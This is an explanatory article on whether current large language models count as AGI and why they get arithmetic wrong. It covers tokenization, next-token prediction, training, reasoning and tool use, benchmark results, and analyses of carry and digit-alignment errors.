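# Whether today's large language models are artificial general intelligence, and why they get arithmetic wrong

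## What the claim says and how a chatbot produces an answer

A large language model (LLM) is a neural network trained on a very large body of text to predict what comes next in a text. LLMs are the core of chatbots such as ChatGPT, which OpenAI released to the public on 30 November 2022. People soon asked whether ChatGPT was an artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly a system that can do nearly all the cognitive tasks a human can. The common answer was no, because a chatbot matches patterns in text and has no goals. On this view, it gets sums wrong when it cannot match them to a pattern it has learned.

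### The claim as the public heard it

Early versions were informal. In NZ Skeptics' *Is ChatGPT an AGI?* (2023), a newsletter article from the January after ChatGPT's launch, the writer explained that such programs repeatedly guess the most likely next word, and doubted that they reason at all. The article included a dissent from Peter Harrison, an IT professional, who credited ChatGPT with several of the abilities an AGI needs. But he thought it fell short of AGI because its network does not change as a result of its conversations, so it does not learn. In *Is ChatGPT Real Progress Toward Human-Level AGI?* (2023), Goertzel, a pioneer of AGI research, put the progress at "perhaps just a teensy bit".

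The phrase "pattern matching" stuck. Here it means answering by resemblance to training examples instead of by a procedure that works for every input. Chomsky, in *The False Promise of ChatGPT*, called the program a "lumbering statistical engine for pattern matching". Cohn-Gordon, in *GPT's Very Inhuman Mind*, notes how often "mere pattern recognition" turns up in discussions of AI, and reads it as contrasting true understanding with a shallow trick. Other writers stressed that LLMs don't want anything. Saba, in *How Did Scientists Succumb to Aunt Edna?*, argued that "statistical predictors" have no beliefs, desires or intentions. He reasoned that a system pursuing a goal must know when it has completed each step of its plan, which requires being able to tell what is now true, and that an LLM cannot do this.

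The evidence came from arithmetic. Paulo Shakarian, a computer scientist at Arizona State University, tried ChatGPT on 1,000 mathematical word problems in early 2023. He said in ASU News' *Do the math* (2023) that the program could not do good multistep inference, and that this made sense because its designers had built it around next-word prediction. Chiang (2023) made the argument most carefully in *ChatGPT Is a Blurry JPEG of the Web*. He wrote that GPT-3, the model underneath ChatGPT, almost always added or subtracted two-digit numbers correctly but was right only ten per cent of the time with five-digit numbers. Few web pages contain "245 + 821", so the model was not simply reciting answers. But its errors suggested that it failed to carry the 1, so it had not worked out the rules either. Chiang concluded that it had only a superficial approximation of arithmetic.

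*The limits of AI* (2023), an article by Harker Aquila in a school newspaper, makes a cruder version of the claim, that ChatGPT cannot compute an answer unless it has seen exactly the same question before. Chiang's observation is evidence against this, because GPT-3 correctly answered many sums it is unlikely to have seen.

In Salon's *ChatGPT and its ilk are still "fake" intelligence* (2023), Gary Smith, an economist at Pomona College, used a puzzle instead of a sum. A box holds three cards: one red on both sides, one blue on both sides, and one red on one side and green on the other. If you draw a card and see a red side, how likely is it that the other side is green? Three sides are red and one of them has green behind it, so the answer is one in three. ChatGPT wrote a long answer using Bayes' theorem and arrived at zero. Smith took this as a sign that it strings related text together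 without understanding the question. But one transcript can only show that the answer was wrong, and Smith's explanation of the error came from his general view of how such programs work.

The claim consists of three separate statements. The AGI claim is that current models are not artificial general intelligence. The no-goals claim is that they match patterns and have no goals, where a goal is a state that a system steers toward across varied circumstances. The arithmetic claim is that models get sums wrong because they match patterns.

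Any of these can be true or false without the others. A pocket calculator has no goals and isn't an AGI, yet it gets arithmetic right. People have goals and general intelligence, but most would get 4,817 × 396 wrong without paper. A chess program has a goal under the definition just given, because it steers toward checkmate whatever its opponent does, but it can do nothing else. The arithmetic claim could also be wrong about the cause. Models might match patterns and get sums wrong, while the errors come from something else, such as the way the software groups digits or the lack of room for written working.

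The claim's age also matters because it was based on the chatbots of 2022 and 2023. Musser reports in *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent* that OpenAI now suggests AGI may have arrived, or be close, with Astra, a model it released in September 2026.

### One sum, step by step

When someone gives an LLM the text "17 + 25 =", software first cuts it into tokens, the units that the model reads and writes. A token may be a word, part of a word, a punctuation mark or a short group of digits, and the full list of possible tokens might have around 100,000 entries, by the estimate in *Lecture Notes on Statistical Physics and Neural Networks* (2026). Ignoring spaces, the sum might become four tokens (17, +, 25 and =), though some models split numbers into single digits. The software then replaces each token with its position in the list. The token "17" could be number 1,114 or number 60,000, so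 its position doesn't show that 17 is one more than 16. Any sense of quantity the model has must come from training.

The model then runs the input once through the whole network, which is called a forward pass. It turns each label into a long list of numbers and sends these lists through a stack of layers. Current LLMs use a design called the transformer, in which a mechanism called attention lets each position draw on the positions before it. The layers can therefore bring information about 17, + and 25 to the position of the equals sign, where the answer has to appear. Each layer multiplies and adds, using parameters fixed during training. The number of layers is the same for an easy sum as for a hard one, which is partly why written steps can help.

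At the end of the pass the model has a score z for every token in its list. A standard formula, the softmax, turns the scores into probabilities:

p(token i) = exp(zᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ)

Every probability is above zero, and together they add up to one. In an invented example, "42" might get 0.95, "32" 0.02, and "43" 0.01, with the other tokens sharing the remaining 0.02. A person would get 32 by adding the columns and forgetting to carry.

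The model outputs only these probabilities, and a simple piece of software chooses the token. The software can take the most probable token every time, or it can draw at random in proportion to the probabilities, in which case this model would answer 42 about nineteen times in twenty. The software then adds the chosen token to the text and runs the longer text, "17 + 25 = 42", through the network again. The next token might be a full stop, and the one after that a marker that ends the reply. A chatbot writes a long essay the same way, with one pass per token.

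These small predictions add up to a prediction about whole texts. The probability of any string of tokens is the product of the probabilities of its parts, each given what came before:

P(x₁, …, xₙ) = P(x₁) × P(x₂ | x₁) × … × P(xₙ | x₁, …, xₙ₋₁)

The formula therefore gives some probability to both "17 + 25 = 42" and "17 + 25 = 32", and it has no separate term for whether an answer is correct.

A chatbot always produces some output because the softmax spreads the whole probability over the token list, whether or not the layers have computed anything useful. It has no built-in equivalent of the error message a calculator shows when it cannot handle an input. The model writes "I don't know" only if it gives those tokens enough probability. As a result, ChatGPT sometimes writes plausible-sounding answers that are incorrect or nonsensical, as OpenAI admitted at launch in a passage that VentureBeat's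 *The hidden danger of ChatGPT and generative AI* reproduces.

Shanahan (2022), in *Talking About Large Language Models*, illustrates this with two prompts, one asking for the first person to walk on the Moon and the other for the place to which Frodo Baggins returned after the destruction of the ring. The answer "Neil Armstrong" is true of the real world and "the Shire" is true only within a novel, but the model produces both by continuing the text with likely words.

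A next-token predictor could still be doing addition, because the steps above determine the form of the output but not how the layers arrive at the scores. A high score for 42 could come from a remembered line of text, a rough resemblance to other sums, or something that amounts to addition. Chiang gives a reason to take the last possibility seriously. He argues that the best way to compress a file of a million sums would probably be to derive the principles of arithmetic and write a calculator program. He thought GPT-3 had not done so, but that finding would not automatically apply to its successors. *LLMs are Not Just Next Token Predictors* (2024) challenges the word "just" in another way, noting that a hard-nosed critic could say LLMs do not even predict words and only crunch numbers.

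### How training sets the probabilities

Pre-training comes first and uses most of the computing. The model receives a stretch of text, assigns a probability to every possible next token, and incurs a penalty of −log p, where p is the probability it assigned to the token that came next. If the text reads "17 + 25 = 42", the penalty is about 0.05 if the model gave 42 a probability of 0.95, and about 3.9 if it gave 0.02. An algorithm then adjusts all the parameters slightly in the direction that lowers the penalty, and the process repeats on more text.

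The Allen Institute for AI has published every stage of this process for one family of models. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes pre-training on up to 5.9 trillion tokens, then training on 100 billion tokens chosen to strengthen mathematics, code and general knowledge, then a shorter stage that prepares the model for long documents. These stages took about 47 days for the larger model, and everything afterwards took roughly nine.

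The result is a text predictor, which makes a poor assistant. When asked a question, it may well continue with more questions, as an exam paper would. Developers change this with fine-tuning, which is further training on a smaller, selected set of examples. In supervised fine-tuning, the examples are prompts paired with good replies, and the penalty is the same as before, as *OLMo-Detect* (2026) explains.

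In reinforcement learning, the model writes whole replies, something scores them, and training raises the probability of replies that score well. For ChatGPT, the scores were based on the judgments of human trainers, who compared and ranked alternative replies, according to PopSci's *OpenAI’s new chatbot offers solid conversations and fewer hot takes*. In the usual form of this method, a second network learns from the rankings and does the scoring. A newer method replaces that network with a fixed rule that checks the answer. *OLMo-Detect* reports that OLMo 2, an earlier model in the Allen Institute's family, was trained this way on two collections of mathematics problems, plus instructions for which a program can verify compliance.

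Shanahan's 2023 explanation describes an LLM as a model of which words are likely to follow in human text, and he holds that this description still applies after fine-tuning with human feedback. It fits less well after training in which a rule rewards the model for correct answers to mathematics problems. The model still outputs a probability for each next token, but those probabilities now also reflect what has led to right answers, so they no longer estimate what a human writer would have put next.

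### Four systems that people call "the model"

Much confusion about arithmetic comes from using one name for different things. Shanahan urged readers early on to separate the bare LLM from the system built around it, and by 2026 there are at least four things to distinguish.

The bare predictor, such as Olmo 3 Base, is a network that has only been pre-trained, and it continues text. Even this can pass for a chatbot if software puts a hidden script before the user's question. In Shanahan's example, the script introduces a clever and knowledgeable AI agent and shows it answering a few questions, including what 2 + 2 is. The most likely continuation is another helpful answer.

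A direct chatbot has been fine-tuned and replies at once. ChatGPT was broadly of this type at its launch, although it sometimes wrote out steps, as it did for Smith's cards. A recent example is Olmo 3 Instruct, which Ettinger and colleagues trained to give short replies without reasoning first. If such a system answers "17 + 25 =" with the single token 42, any calculation it did took place entirely inside one forward pass.

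A reasoning model, such as Olmo 3 Think, writes a long series of intermediate steps, called a chain of thought, before it answers. On the same sum it might write that 7 and 5 make 12, put down the 2, carry the 1, add 1 and 1 and 2, and then give 42. Each written step becomes part of the text that later passes can use. Think and Instruct start from the same base model, and according to *The Hidden Cost of Thinking* (2026), the developers fine-tuned Instruct on written reasoning too, because this improved its mathematics and code without making its replies longer.

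An agent with tools can hand work to other programs. The model writes a request, such as one for a calculator to add 17 and 25. The surrounding software runs the calculator and puts the result into the text, and the model continues from there, making more requests if needed. Mozilla's *You do the math* calls this orchestration. The model still has to request the right sum and copy the result correctly, but it no longer does the adding. The returned result also matters to the claim that these models have no goals. Saba was arguing about a "passive" model that could not find out whether a step of its plan had worked, while an agent at least receives a report.

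In late 2026, leading chatbots usually use a reasoning model with tools, though they may still answer a quick question directly. Musser describes today's LLMs as able to call on other computational modules to make up for their weaknesses. A small model running on a laptop may have no tools, and researchers often switch tools off to find out what the network can do alone. The complaints of early 2023 were mostly about direct chatbots. An answer from a calculator can look exactly like one from a single forward pass.

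## How often language models get arithmetic wrong

Error rates in arithmetic depend on the model, the length of the numbers, and whether the model answers directly, writes out steps first or uses a tool. Some well-known scores mix these three methods.

### Scores from 2020 and 2023

In 2020, OpenAI tested GPT-3 on 2,000 random problems of each type. In the main version of the test, several solved examples came before each problem. The model got every two-digit addition right and 80.2 per cent of three-digit additions. It scored about 25 per cent on four-digit addition and subtraction and 9 to 10 per cent on five-digit problems, which agrees with the figures Chiang later used. It got only 29.2 per cent of two-digit multiplications right. On four-digit addition, it scored 25.5 per cent with several solved examples, 14 per cent with one and 4 per cent with none.

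*How well do Large Language Models perform in Arithmetic tasks?* (Yuan, Yuan and colleagues, 2023) tested ChatGPT, GPT-4 and other models on 401 expressions, from single-digit sums to logarithms. ChatGPT got 74 per cent right and GPT-4 got 84 per cent. On addition and subtraction with numbers up to a trillion, ChatGPT scored 97 per cent and GPT-4 scored 99 per cent. But both models got all 25 multiplications of integers up to 100,000 wrong.

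These scores mix direct answers with written steps, because the models could do either. Yuan and colleagues noticed that ChatGPT was very likely to get long expressions wrong when it answered directly. GPT-4 always worked through such expressions step by step and scored 96 per cent on them, compared with ChatGPT's 68 per cent. That suggests written steps help, though GPT-4 was also the better model in general.

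Total scores also varied with the wording of the prompt, from 65 to 75 per cent for ChatGPT and from 5 to 28 per cent for LLaMA 65B, an early model from Meta. Some of ChatGPT's variation may have come from the marking, because long explanations could cause errors in the program that picked out the final number.

### Direct answers

The clearest figures on direct answers from more recent models come from *Not All LLM Reasoning is Visible in the Chain-of-Thought* (Baherwani, Goldstein and Panda, 2026), which tested 13 models on the same 1,000 random products of two four-digit numbers. Each model had reasoning switched off, saw ten solved examples and was told to reply with just the number. GLM-4.7 got the fewest right, at 31.5 per cent, and Qwen3.5-397B the most, at 99.3 per cent. GPT-5.5 got 98.5 per cent, Gemini 3 Flash 96.0, Claude Opus 4.5 71.8 and GPT-5.2 33.2.

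They write that they chose four digits because most models get more than 90 per cent of three-digit products right without reasoning, while five-digit products are beyond frontier models (the most capable of their time). They give no scores for either claim. The claim about five digits would be more convincing with scores, since two models are close to perfect at four digits.

There is indirect support for it in Balter, Jerzak and Jerzak (2026), in *Multiplication in Multimodal LLMs*. They measured the difficulty of a product by its "load" C, the total number of digits in the two factors times the number of digits that aren't zero. For 47 × 36 this is 4 × 4 = 16. They then fitted a curve to each model's results. For GPT-5.4 and ordinary typed numerals, the curve is approximately

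P(correct) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(11.08 − 0.1614 C)))

Multiplying two three-digit numbers without zeros has a load of 36, and the formula gives the model a 99 per cent chance of a right answer. The chance falls to 68 per cent for two four-digit numbers, which have a load of 64, and to below 1 per cent for two five-digit numbers, which have a load of 100. Grok 4.20's chance of a right answer falls to 50 per cent at nearly the same load as GPT-5.4's.

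Balter and colleagues varied the size and format of the numbers but did not compare direct answers with written steps, so these curves may not measure direct answering alone. Gemini 3.1 Pro made no errors at loads up to 100 and began to make them only around 360, when multiplying two ten-digit numbers. It also used at least ten times as many output tokens as the other models, which suggests that the extra writing can make a large difference. Accuracy was often lower when the team presented the same problems as images or, for some models, as audio. The models could read the numbers more than 99 per cent of the time, so most of the errors came from the calculation.

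The direct-answer scores are a poor basis for ranking models, as Baherwani and colleagues warn. Some models wrote out steps despite being told not to, and the team discarded those replies. If a model does this mostly on hard problems, its score goes up because the remaining problems are easier. The team could prevent this for most models by writing the start of each reply, but it could not do so for GPT-5.5, GPT-5.2 or Claude Opus 4.6.

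The way a company or laboratory runs a model also affects its score. Qwen3.5-397B scored 99.3 per cent through an outside provider and 90.6 per cent on the team's own machines. On those machines it scored zero when the prompt contained no solved examples. The network was the same each time, so the zero cannot mean it was unable to multiply.

A model that does well on one kind of problem may do badly on another. The team also tested expressions with five to seven nested operations on numbers between −99 and 99. Qwen3.5-397B, the best at four-digit products, got only 18.9 per cent of these right, while GPT-5.5 got 99.8 per cent.

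### Written steps

*Sketchpad* (Mohsenvand, 2026) tested ten language models on much longer numbers, and fixed the problems and the scoring rule before running any model. There were 220 problems, 20 at each of 11 lengths. The sums used numbers of 10, 30, 100, 300 or 1,000 digits, and the products used numbers of 2, 4, 6, 10, 15 or 20 digits. The prompt asked for the exact integer. The larger models ran with reasoning switched on and could use up to 32,768 tokens for their working and answer together. If a model ran out of tokens, its reply counted as wrong.

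The table gives the number of exact answers out of 20 at each of the harder lengths, and the total out of 220. At each length left out, every model listed except Qwen3.5-27B got at least 19 of 20.

| Model | Sums, 100 digits | Sums, 300 | Sums, 1,000 | Products, 10 digits | Products, 15 | Products, 20 | All 220 | Failures that ran out of tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 20 | 18 | 19 | 20 | 20 | 20 | 217 | 0 of 3 |
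| Claude Opus 5.5 | 20 | 19 | 17 | 20 | 20 | 20 | 216 | 0 of 4 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 20 | 18 | 9 | 20 | 20 | 20 | 207 | 9 of 13 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 19 | 18 | 2 | 20 | 20 | 20 | 199 | 17 of 21 |
| Mistral-Large-4 | 14 | 7 | 0 | 20 | 20 | 7 | 168 | 48 of 52 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 17 | 6 | 0 | 19 | 9 | 5 | 156 | 18 of 64 |
| GLM-5.3 | 11 | 4 | 0 | 20 | 16 | 2 | 152 | 63 of 68 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 10 | 0 | 0 | 20 | 16 | 3 | 149 | 68 of 71 |
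| Qwen3.5-27B | 8 | 1 | 0 | 14 | 6 | 7 | 121 | 93 of 99 |

GPT-6.1 Sol, Claude Opus 5.5 and Gemini 4 Argon got every product right, as well as every sum of up to 100 digits, which is far longer than any number on a shopping bill or tax return. Their only errors were on sums of 300 or 1,000 digits.

The open-weight models, whose developers publish the parameters for others to run, did worse. The five from DeepSeek-V4-Pro to gpt-oss-120b failed 276 times in total, and ran out of tokens in 214 of those cases. A 1,000-digit sum has 1,000 columns, so the budget allows only about 32 tokens per column, including the final answer. A model that writes a full sentence about each carry won't finish. Gemma 4 31B was the exception, with complete but wrong answers in 46 of its 64 failures. Some of the unfinished replies might have ended in right answers with a larger budget, but the test doesn't show which.

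Written steps don't help every model. The smallest model tested, Qwen3.5-0.8B, got 23 problems right without a chain of thought and 3 with one. With a chain of thought, it ran out of tokens on all 217 problems it failed.

The budget did not cause the errors of GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5, since both models finished well within it. Their wrong answers differed from the correct sum in 1 to 637 digits. Mohsenvand calls such errors silent because the reply has the same form as a correct one, so a user who doesn't check the sum gets no warning.

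An earlier study, *Beyond Accuracy* (Patil, Kumar and colleagues, April 2026), reported much worse results. It started from a finding in *Faith and Fate* that GPT-4 scored 59 per cent when multiplying three-digit numbers but 4 per cent with four-digit numbers. *Beyond Accuracy* tested seven models, including GPT-4o Mini, Claude 3.5 Haiku and DeepSeek V3, and made problems harder in nine separate ways. One was to lengthen the numbers being multiplied from 1 digit to 15. GPT-4o Mini and Claude 3.5 Haiku scored 100 per cent up to eight digits, but all seven models scored zero at 15 digits.

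Five of the models in Mohsenvand's test got all 20 of their 15-digit products right. Mohsenvand accepted only the exact integer, while Patil and colleagues accepted any answer within 0.5 per cent of the true value, so strict marking cannot explain the difference. The most obvious change is in the models. DeepSeek V3 scored zero, while its successor DeepSeek-V4-Pro got 20 out of 20. Gemma 3 12B also scored zero, while the larger Gemma 4 31B got 9.

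The two studies also differed in their prompts and in how much working they allowed the models. Patil and colleagues told their models to solve each problem step by step and put the answer on its own line. Mohsenvand's prompt did not mention steps, but the models had reasoning switched on and could use up to 32,768 tokens. Nobody ran the old models under the new conditions, so the two studies cannot show how much each change contributed.

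Patil and colleagues attributed the failure to the number of digit pairs a model must combine. Multiplying two 15-digit numbers involves 15 × 15 = 225 pairs, which they considered far beyond any model's capacity. Multiplying two 20-digit numbers involves 400, yet four of Mohsenvand's models got all 20 of those products right. The limit therefore applied to particular models under particular conditions.

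This is also a reason for caution about the study's main conclusion. When the models had to add up many single-digit products (3 × 2 + 6 × 5 and so on), all seven were perfect with 12 products and scored zero with 30. The study attributes this to a hard limit in the transformer's design that larger models cannot overcome. But as the 15-digit products show, a failure shared by seven models doesn't establish a limit for the whole design.

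The study's scores also don't match its stated sample size. It reports 50 problems at each level, so every score should be a multiple of 2 per cent, yet some are 17 and 67 per cent. Those scores would fit six problems per level better than 50.

### What a good score cannot guarantee

Twenty problems per length is a small sample. A model with a true error rate of 14 per cent would still get all 20 right about one time in twenty. Pooling the lengths gives a tighter estimate. The three leading models each got all 120 products right, which would be similarly unlikely if their average error rate on such products were above about 2.5 per cent. Mohsenvand ran each model once per problem and treats a difference of a few problems between two models as chance, so the one-point gap between GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5 is not evidence that either is more accurate.

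A larger sample would narrow these ranges, but it would still give only an estimate for a sum that nobody has tried. Mohsenvand proves that no finite set of tests can establish that a model will always be right if each step of a calculation can read the earlier steps, as in a chain of thought. The software Lean has checked the proof.

The proof constructs a model with a hidden flaw. At each step this model must report a state, u or v, and the right answer is always u. One part of the model looks up the correct state and gives u a lead of R over v. Another part, a single attention head that reads all the text so far, adds this amount to the score of v:

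4Rk / (e^c + n)

Here n is the number of tokens after the first one, k is how many of those tokens mark a step, and c is a constant that the model's designer can choose. As the text grows, k approaches half of n, so the added amount approaches 2R, which is enough to overturn the lead.

A larger c delays the failure. If the longest test has M tokens, setting e^c = 3M + 5 puts the failure beyond every test. With M = 100, the head has added less than half of R when a run reaches the tested length. The amount first exceeds R at step 152, and from then on the model outputs v. Longer tests can catch this model, but another model with a large enough c will pass those tests too.

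The theorem shows that test scores alone cannot rule out such a flaw in GPT-6.1 Sol, not that the model has one. Mohsenvand also proves that the model stays exact if earlier text never shifts any candidate answer's score by as much as half of the smallest lead that a correct answer has over its rivals. Ruling out a flaw this way requires analysing the network itself.

### A small model with a guarantee

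Mohsenvand's own system, Sketchpad, avoids the problem by hiding the earlier steps from the model. It uses Qwen3.5-0.8B, the smallest model in the comparison, with some additional training. Ordinary software writes the problem on a grid and shows the model an image of three cells at a time. For addition, these cells are the carry, the top digit and the bottom digit of one column.

To add 17 and 25, the model first receives a blank, a 7 and a 5, and outputs 12. The software writes down the 2 and puts the 1 at the top of the next column. The model then receives 1, 1 and 2, and outputs 4. The next column is empty, so the model outputs a signal to stop. It never receives the rest of the sum or what it wrote before, so it can't distinguish a column in the middle of a 1,000-digit sum from a column in a two-digit sum.

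This makes the number of possible inputs finite. For addition, the carry cell is blank or 1, and each of the two digit cells is blank or one of ten digits, which gives 2 × 11 × 11 = 242 cases. Subtraction, multiplication, division, square roots and greatest common divisors bring the total to 2,446. The model is exact at every length if and only if it is right in every case that can come up. At each step, if the sheet is correct so far, the next view is one of the cases already checked, so the model's output is right and the sheet stays correct.

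Mohsenvand checked all 2,446 cases on a laptop in three and a half minutes, and the model got every one right. In the closest case, the correct token's score was 3.02 above the next best. Rounding differences can't change an answer unless they shift the scores by at least 1.51, half that lead. The guarantee holds only for the version and hardware that passed the check. In an earlier version of the system, storing the parameters at lower precision turned some of the correct tokens' leads of 9.4 into deficits of 8.9.

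Sketchpad got all 220 problems in the comparison right. Without the extra training, Qwen3.5-0.8B passed only 12 of the 2,446 cases. Sketchpad also relies heavily on ordinary code, which keeps the record and moves from column to column in a long sum, while the network supplies the addition table. The guarantee depends on this code being correct. The method is also slow, taking a median of two seconds on a laptop for sums and differences of up to 20 digits. Sketchpad's perfect score is therefore little evidence of whether a chatbot could do long addition reliably on its own.

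### Tools

When a calculator or a Python script does the sum, any remaining errors come from how the model uses the tool. Mohsenvand measured some of these errors with a version of Sketchpad that holds a conversation and calls the sheet as a tool. That version has only 0.8 billion parameters, so its error rates don't apply to the leading chatbots.

With four examples in the prompt but no extra training, the model called the sheet in 81 per cent of the cases that needed it. Training raised this to 99 per cent. The trained model also wrote the right calculation for 93 per cent of word problems similar to its training data.

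The trained version did much worse on 1,069 new problems from GSM8K, a set of multi-step grade-school word problems. It called the sheet on 619 of them and got 327 right, while the original model, without the sheet, got 368 of the same 619. Exact code did the requested calculations, so errors in those calculations can't explain the 292 wrong answers. The trained version also did slightly worse on the 450 problems where it did not call the sheet, getting 198 right against the original's 219. Mohsenvand therefore blames a loss of multi-step reasoning during training.

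## What the wrong answers look like

Addition is awkward for a program that writes from left to right, because the first digit of the answer can depend on the last digits of the numbers being added. For example, 4738 + 5261 is 9999, but 4738 + 5262 is 10000. A person adding the second pair on paper starts at the right, where 8 + 2 makes 10, and carries a 1 through every column before writing the leading 1. A model that answers directly has to work out that carry within the forward pass that produces its first token. A chain of thought avoids this problem by letting the model work through the columns from the right and then copy out the result.

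Models' arithmetic errors occur mostly where a carry is hard to foresee or where the division into tokens makes it hard to line up the digits. There would be no obvious reason for this pattern if the errors came from drawing on similar sums in the training data.

### Two kinds of mistake in long sums

The broadest evidence comes from a Google paper, *AI-rithmetic* (Bie, Dick and colleagues, 2026). It tested Claude Opus 4.1, GPT-4o, GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemma 3 27B, plus a version of Gemini 2.5 Pro that could run code. It gave each model 100 pairs of numbers to add at each length from 1 to 100 digits, with both numbers in a pair the same length, and the instruction "Write just the answer."

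A reply counted as correct if any number in it was the right sum. Even with this lenient marking, every model without code became much less accurate as the numbers grew, and most already made some errors at 20 digits. The version with code did far better, but it failed when it didn't use the code or when it miscopied the result.

The prompt told the models not to show their working, but some of them can write hidden steps before answering, and the study does not report how much they wrote. We therefore can't assume that the scores reflect only direct answers. The scores are also out of date for the best models, which made no errors at this length in Mohsenvand's test. The study is more useful for the kinds of error it found.

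One kind of wrong answer is the close-carry error. In 11 + 19 = 30, the units column comes to exactly 10, just enough to carry, so an answer in the twenties has missed the carry. In 10 + 19 = 29, the units column comes to 9, just short of a carry, so an answer in the thirties has added a carry that shouldn't be there. Bie and colleagues counted a close-carry error if the first wrong digit from the left was one too low and the column to its right came to 10, or one too high and that column came to 9. These totals include any carry into the column. An answer of 9,000 to 4738 + 5262 would qualify, because the thousands column comes to 4 + 5 + 1 = 10 and the leading 1 is missing.

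The other kind of error is misalignment, where the model adds digits from different columns, like a person who has written one number a place too far to the left. The correct answer to 555555 + 123456 is 679011. If the first number slips one place, the sum becomes 5555550 + 123456 = 5679006. The researchers counted an answer as misaligned if at least its first six digits matched those of a sum shifted by up to ten places. A random answer would pass that test about 0.002 per cent of the time.

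Close-carry errors and misaligned numbers together explain 87.9 per cent of Claude Opus 4.1's errors, 62.9 per cent of GPT-5's and 92.4 per cent of Gemini 2.5 Pro's. For the other three models without code, the share is between 55.6 and 77.5 per cent. Claude Opus 4.1 mostly made close-carry errors, while GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro mostly misaligned the numbers. Some of the unexplained errors were runaway answers, which had at least 50 per cent more digits than the true sum and were sometimes thousands of digits long.

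Few errors would fit the definition of a close-carry error by chance. About a fifth of columns add up to 9 or 10, so if a model's off-by-one errors fell on random columns and were equally likely to be high or low, about one in ten would fit.

### Carries that start several columns away

A simple shortcut would produce many of these close-carry errors. Baeumel, van Genabith and Ostermann (2025), in *The Lookahead Limitation*, propose that a model writing a digit takes account of only the next column to the right. For two numbers, if the digits in that column add up to t, the carry must be one of

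⌊t / 10⌋ or ⌊(t + 1) / 10⌋

where ⌊ ⌋ means rounding down. The second value allows for a 1 arriving from further right. In 147 + 293, the tens digits add up to 13, so both values are 1 and the first digit of the answer is certain to be 4. In 147 + 255, the tens digits add up to 9, so the carry could be 0 or 1. The units column would settle the matter, but the shortcut ignores it and picks at random. Half the time the answer starts with 3 instead of 4.

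They tested this on two small models that write one digit per token, Mistral-7B and Gemma-7B, with 100 sums for each of five carry patterns. The models struggled with the first digit in the two patterns where the tens digits add up to 9, such as 246 + 155 = 401 and 256 + 142 = 398. The second sum has no carries, so the number of carries doesn't explain the difficulty. The models have trouble determining whether a carry will reach the first digit.

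Llama-3-8B, which groups three digits into a token, showed the same weakness on six-digit numbers. It was less accurate on sums like 111,382 + 111,634 = 223,016, where a carry from the tens column passes through the hundreds into the first token.

The overall scores fit the rule less well than Baeumel and colleagues suggest. They predict that 97.4 per cent of first digits will be right, because two digits can add up to any of 19 totals, from 0 to 18, and the shortcut is unreliable only when the total is 9. Gemma got 97.1 per cent right with no solved example and 98.0 per cent with one. But the prediction treats all 19 totals as equally common, when 10 of the 100 possible pairs of digits add up to 9, more than for any other total. With random digits, the rule would get about 95 per cent right, so Gemma did better than a strict one-digit lookahead allows.

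The rule also predicts that adding more numbers lowers accuracy, because the incoming carry can be larger. In 186 + 261 + 198 + 256, the tens digits add up to 28, so the carry into the hundreds could be 2 or 3. Both models' accuracy on the first digit fell roughly as predicted when the number of addends grew.

A less rigid version of the idea may explain Gemma's extra accuracy. Wen, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *The Shape of Addition*, suggest that a model forms a rough estimate of everything to the right of the digit it is writing. They call the exact value of this quantity the carry potential, Φ. It is the total of the next column divided by 10, plus the total of the column after that divided by 100, and so on. In 123 + 392 + 136, the tens digits add up to 14 and the units digits to 11, so for the hundreds digit

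Φ = 14/10 + 11/100 = 1.51

Rounding down gives the correct carry, 1. In their account, the model's estimate is Φ plus some random noise, and the model rounds the noisy value down. It makes an error when the noise pushes the estimate across a whole number. If the noise has standard deviation σ and δ is the fractional part of Φ, the chance of an error is

P(error) = Q(δ/σ) + Q((1 − δ)/σ)

where Q(x) is the chance that a standard normal variable exceeds x.

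They tested the formula on Qwen3-4B, a small model, with 10,000 sums of three ten-digit numbers. Errors peaked near whole-number values of Φ and were rarest halfway between them. The formula fit best with σ at about 0.05, where it explained 80 per cent of the variation in the error rate. With that much noise, a carry potential of 1.51 almost never causes an error, while one of 1.95 causes one about 16 per cent of the time.

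The pair of sums at the start of this section is much harder. For the leading digit, Φ is 0.9999 in 4738 + 5261 and exactly 1 in 4738 + 5262. A model with this level of noise could hardly distinguish the two sums and would get each wrong about half the time. This estimate is only an illustration, because the noise level comes from one model and a different kind of sum.

Wen and colleagues also tested whether the carry was the weak point. They trained probes, which are small classifiers that read a quantity from a model's internal numbers, to recover the column total and the carry. Combining the two readings gave the right digit 86.7 per cent of the time. Replacing the carry reading with the true carry raised this to 96.0 per cent, while replacing the column total with its true value raised it only to 90.5 per cent. Qwen3-4B seems to add the digits within a column well but to be less reliable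 about the carry from the column to the right.

A lookahead rule or a noisy running estimate applies just as well to numbers that have never appeared in any text, so these results don't fit the idea that a model looks up a similar sum. But critics were right that these small models had not fully learned addition, because neither method works for every input.

### Digits in groups of three

The way software splits numbers into tokens helps explain why models misalign digits. GPT-5 groups digits in threes from the left, so 1234567 becomes 123, 456 and 7. GPT-4o does the same, and Claude Opus 4.1 appears to as well, based on token counts. The Gemini and Gemma models seem to read one digit at a time.

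When a model misaligned two numbers, the most common shift was one token, which is three digits for Claude Opus 4.1 and GPT-4o and one digit for the Gemini and Gemma models.

GPT-5 was also more accurate when the length of the numbers was a multiple of three. At those lengths, every group has three digits and a place value a thousand times that of the next. A seven-digit number ends in a group with a single digit, so the group before it has a place value only ten times as large. Bie and colleagues show that accuracy follows this pattern, but not exactly how the short group causes errors. Grouping may still help in general, because the models that read single digits tended to misalign numbers more often.

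In an earlier experiment, reported in *Tokenization counts*, Singh and Strouse (2024) asked the March 2023 versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 to add numbers with seven to nine digits. Putting commas in the numbers forced the software to group digits from the right, so that 8302080 became 8, 302 and 080 instead of 830, 208 and 0. On 90 problems, GPT-3.5's accuracy rose from 75.6 to 97.8 per cent and GPT-4's from 84.4 to 98.9 per cent.

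Commas helped because they group the digits from the right. Spaces, full stops, dollar signs and hash signs in the same places worked about as well with GPT-3.5, so the improvement didn't depend on numbers with commas being common in training data. Commas also give the model more tokens to process, and so more computation. Singh and Strouse tested whether this explained the improvement by putting separators between groups counted from the left and, separately, by adding extra spaces around the plus and equals signs. Neither change brought the improvement.

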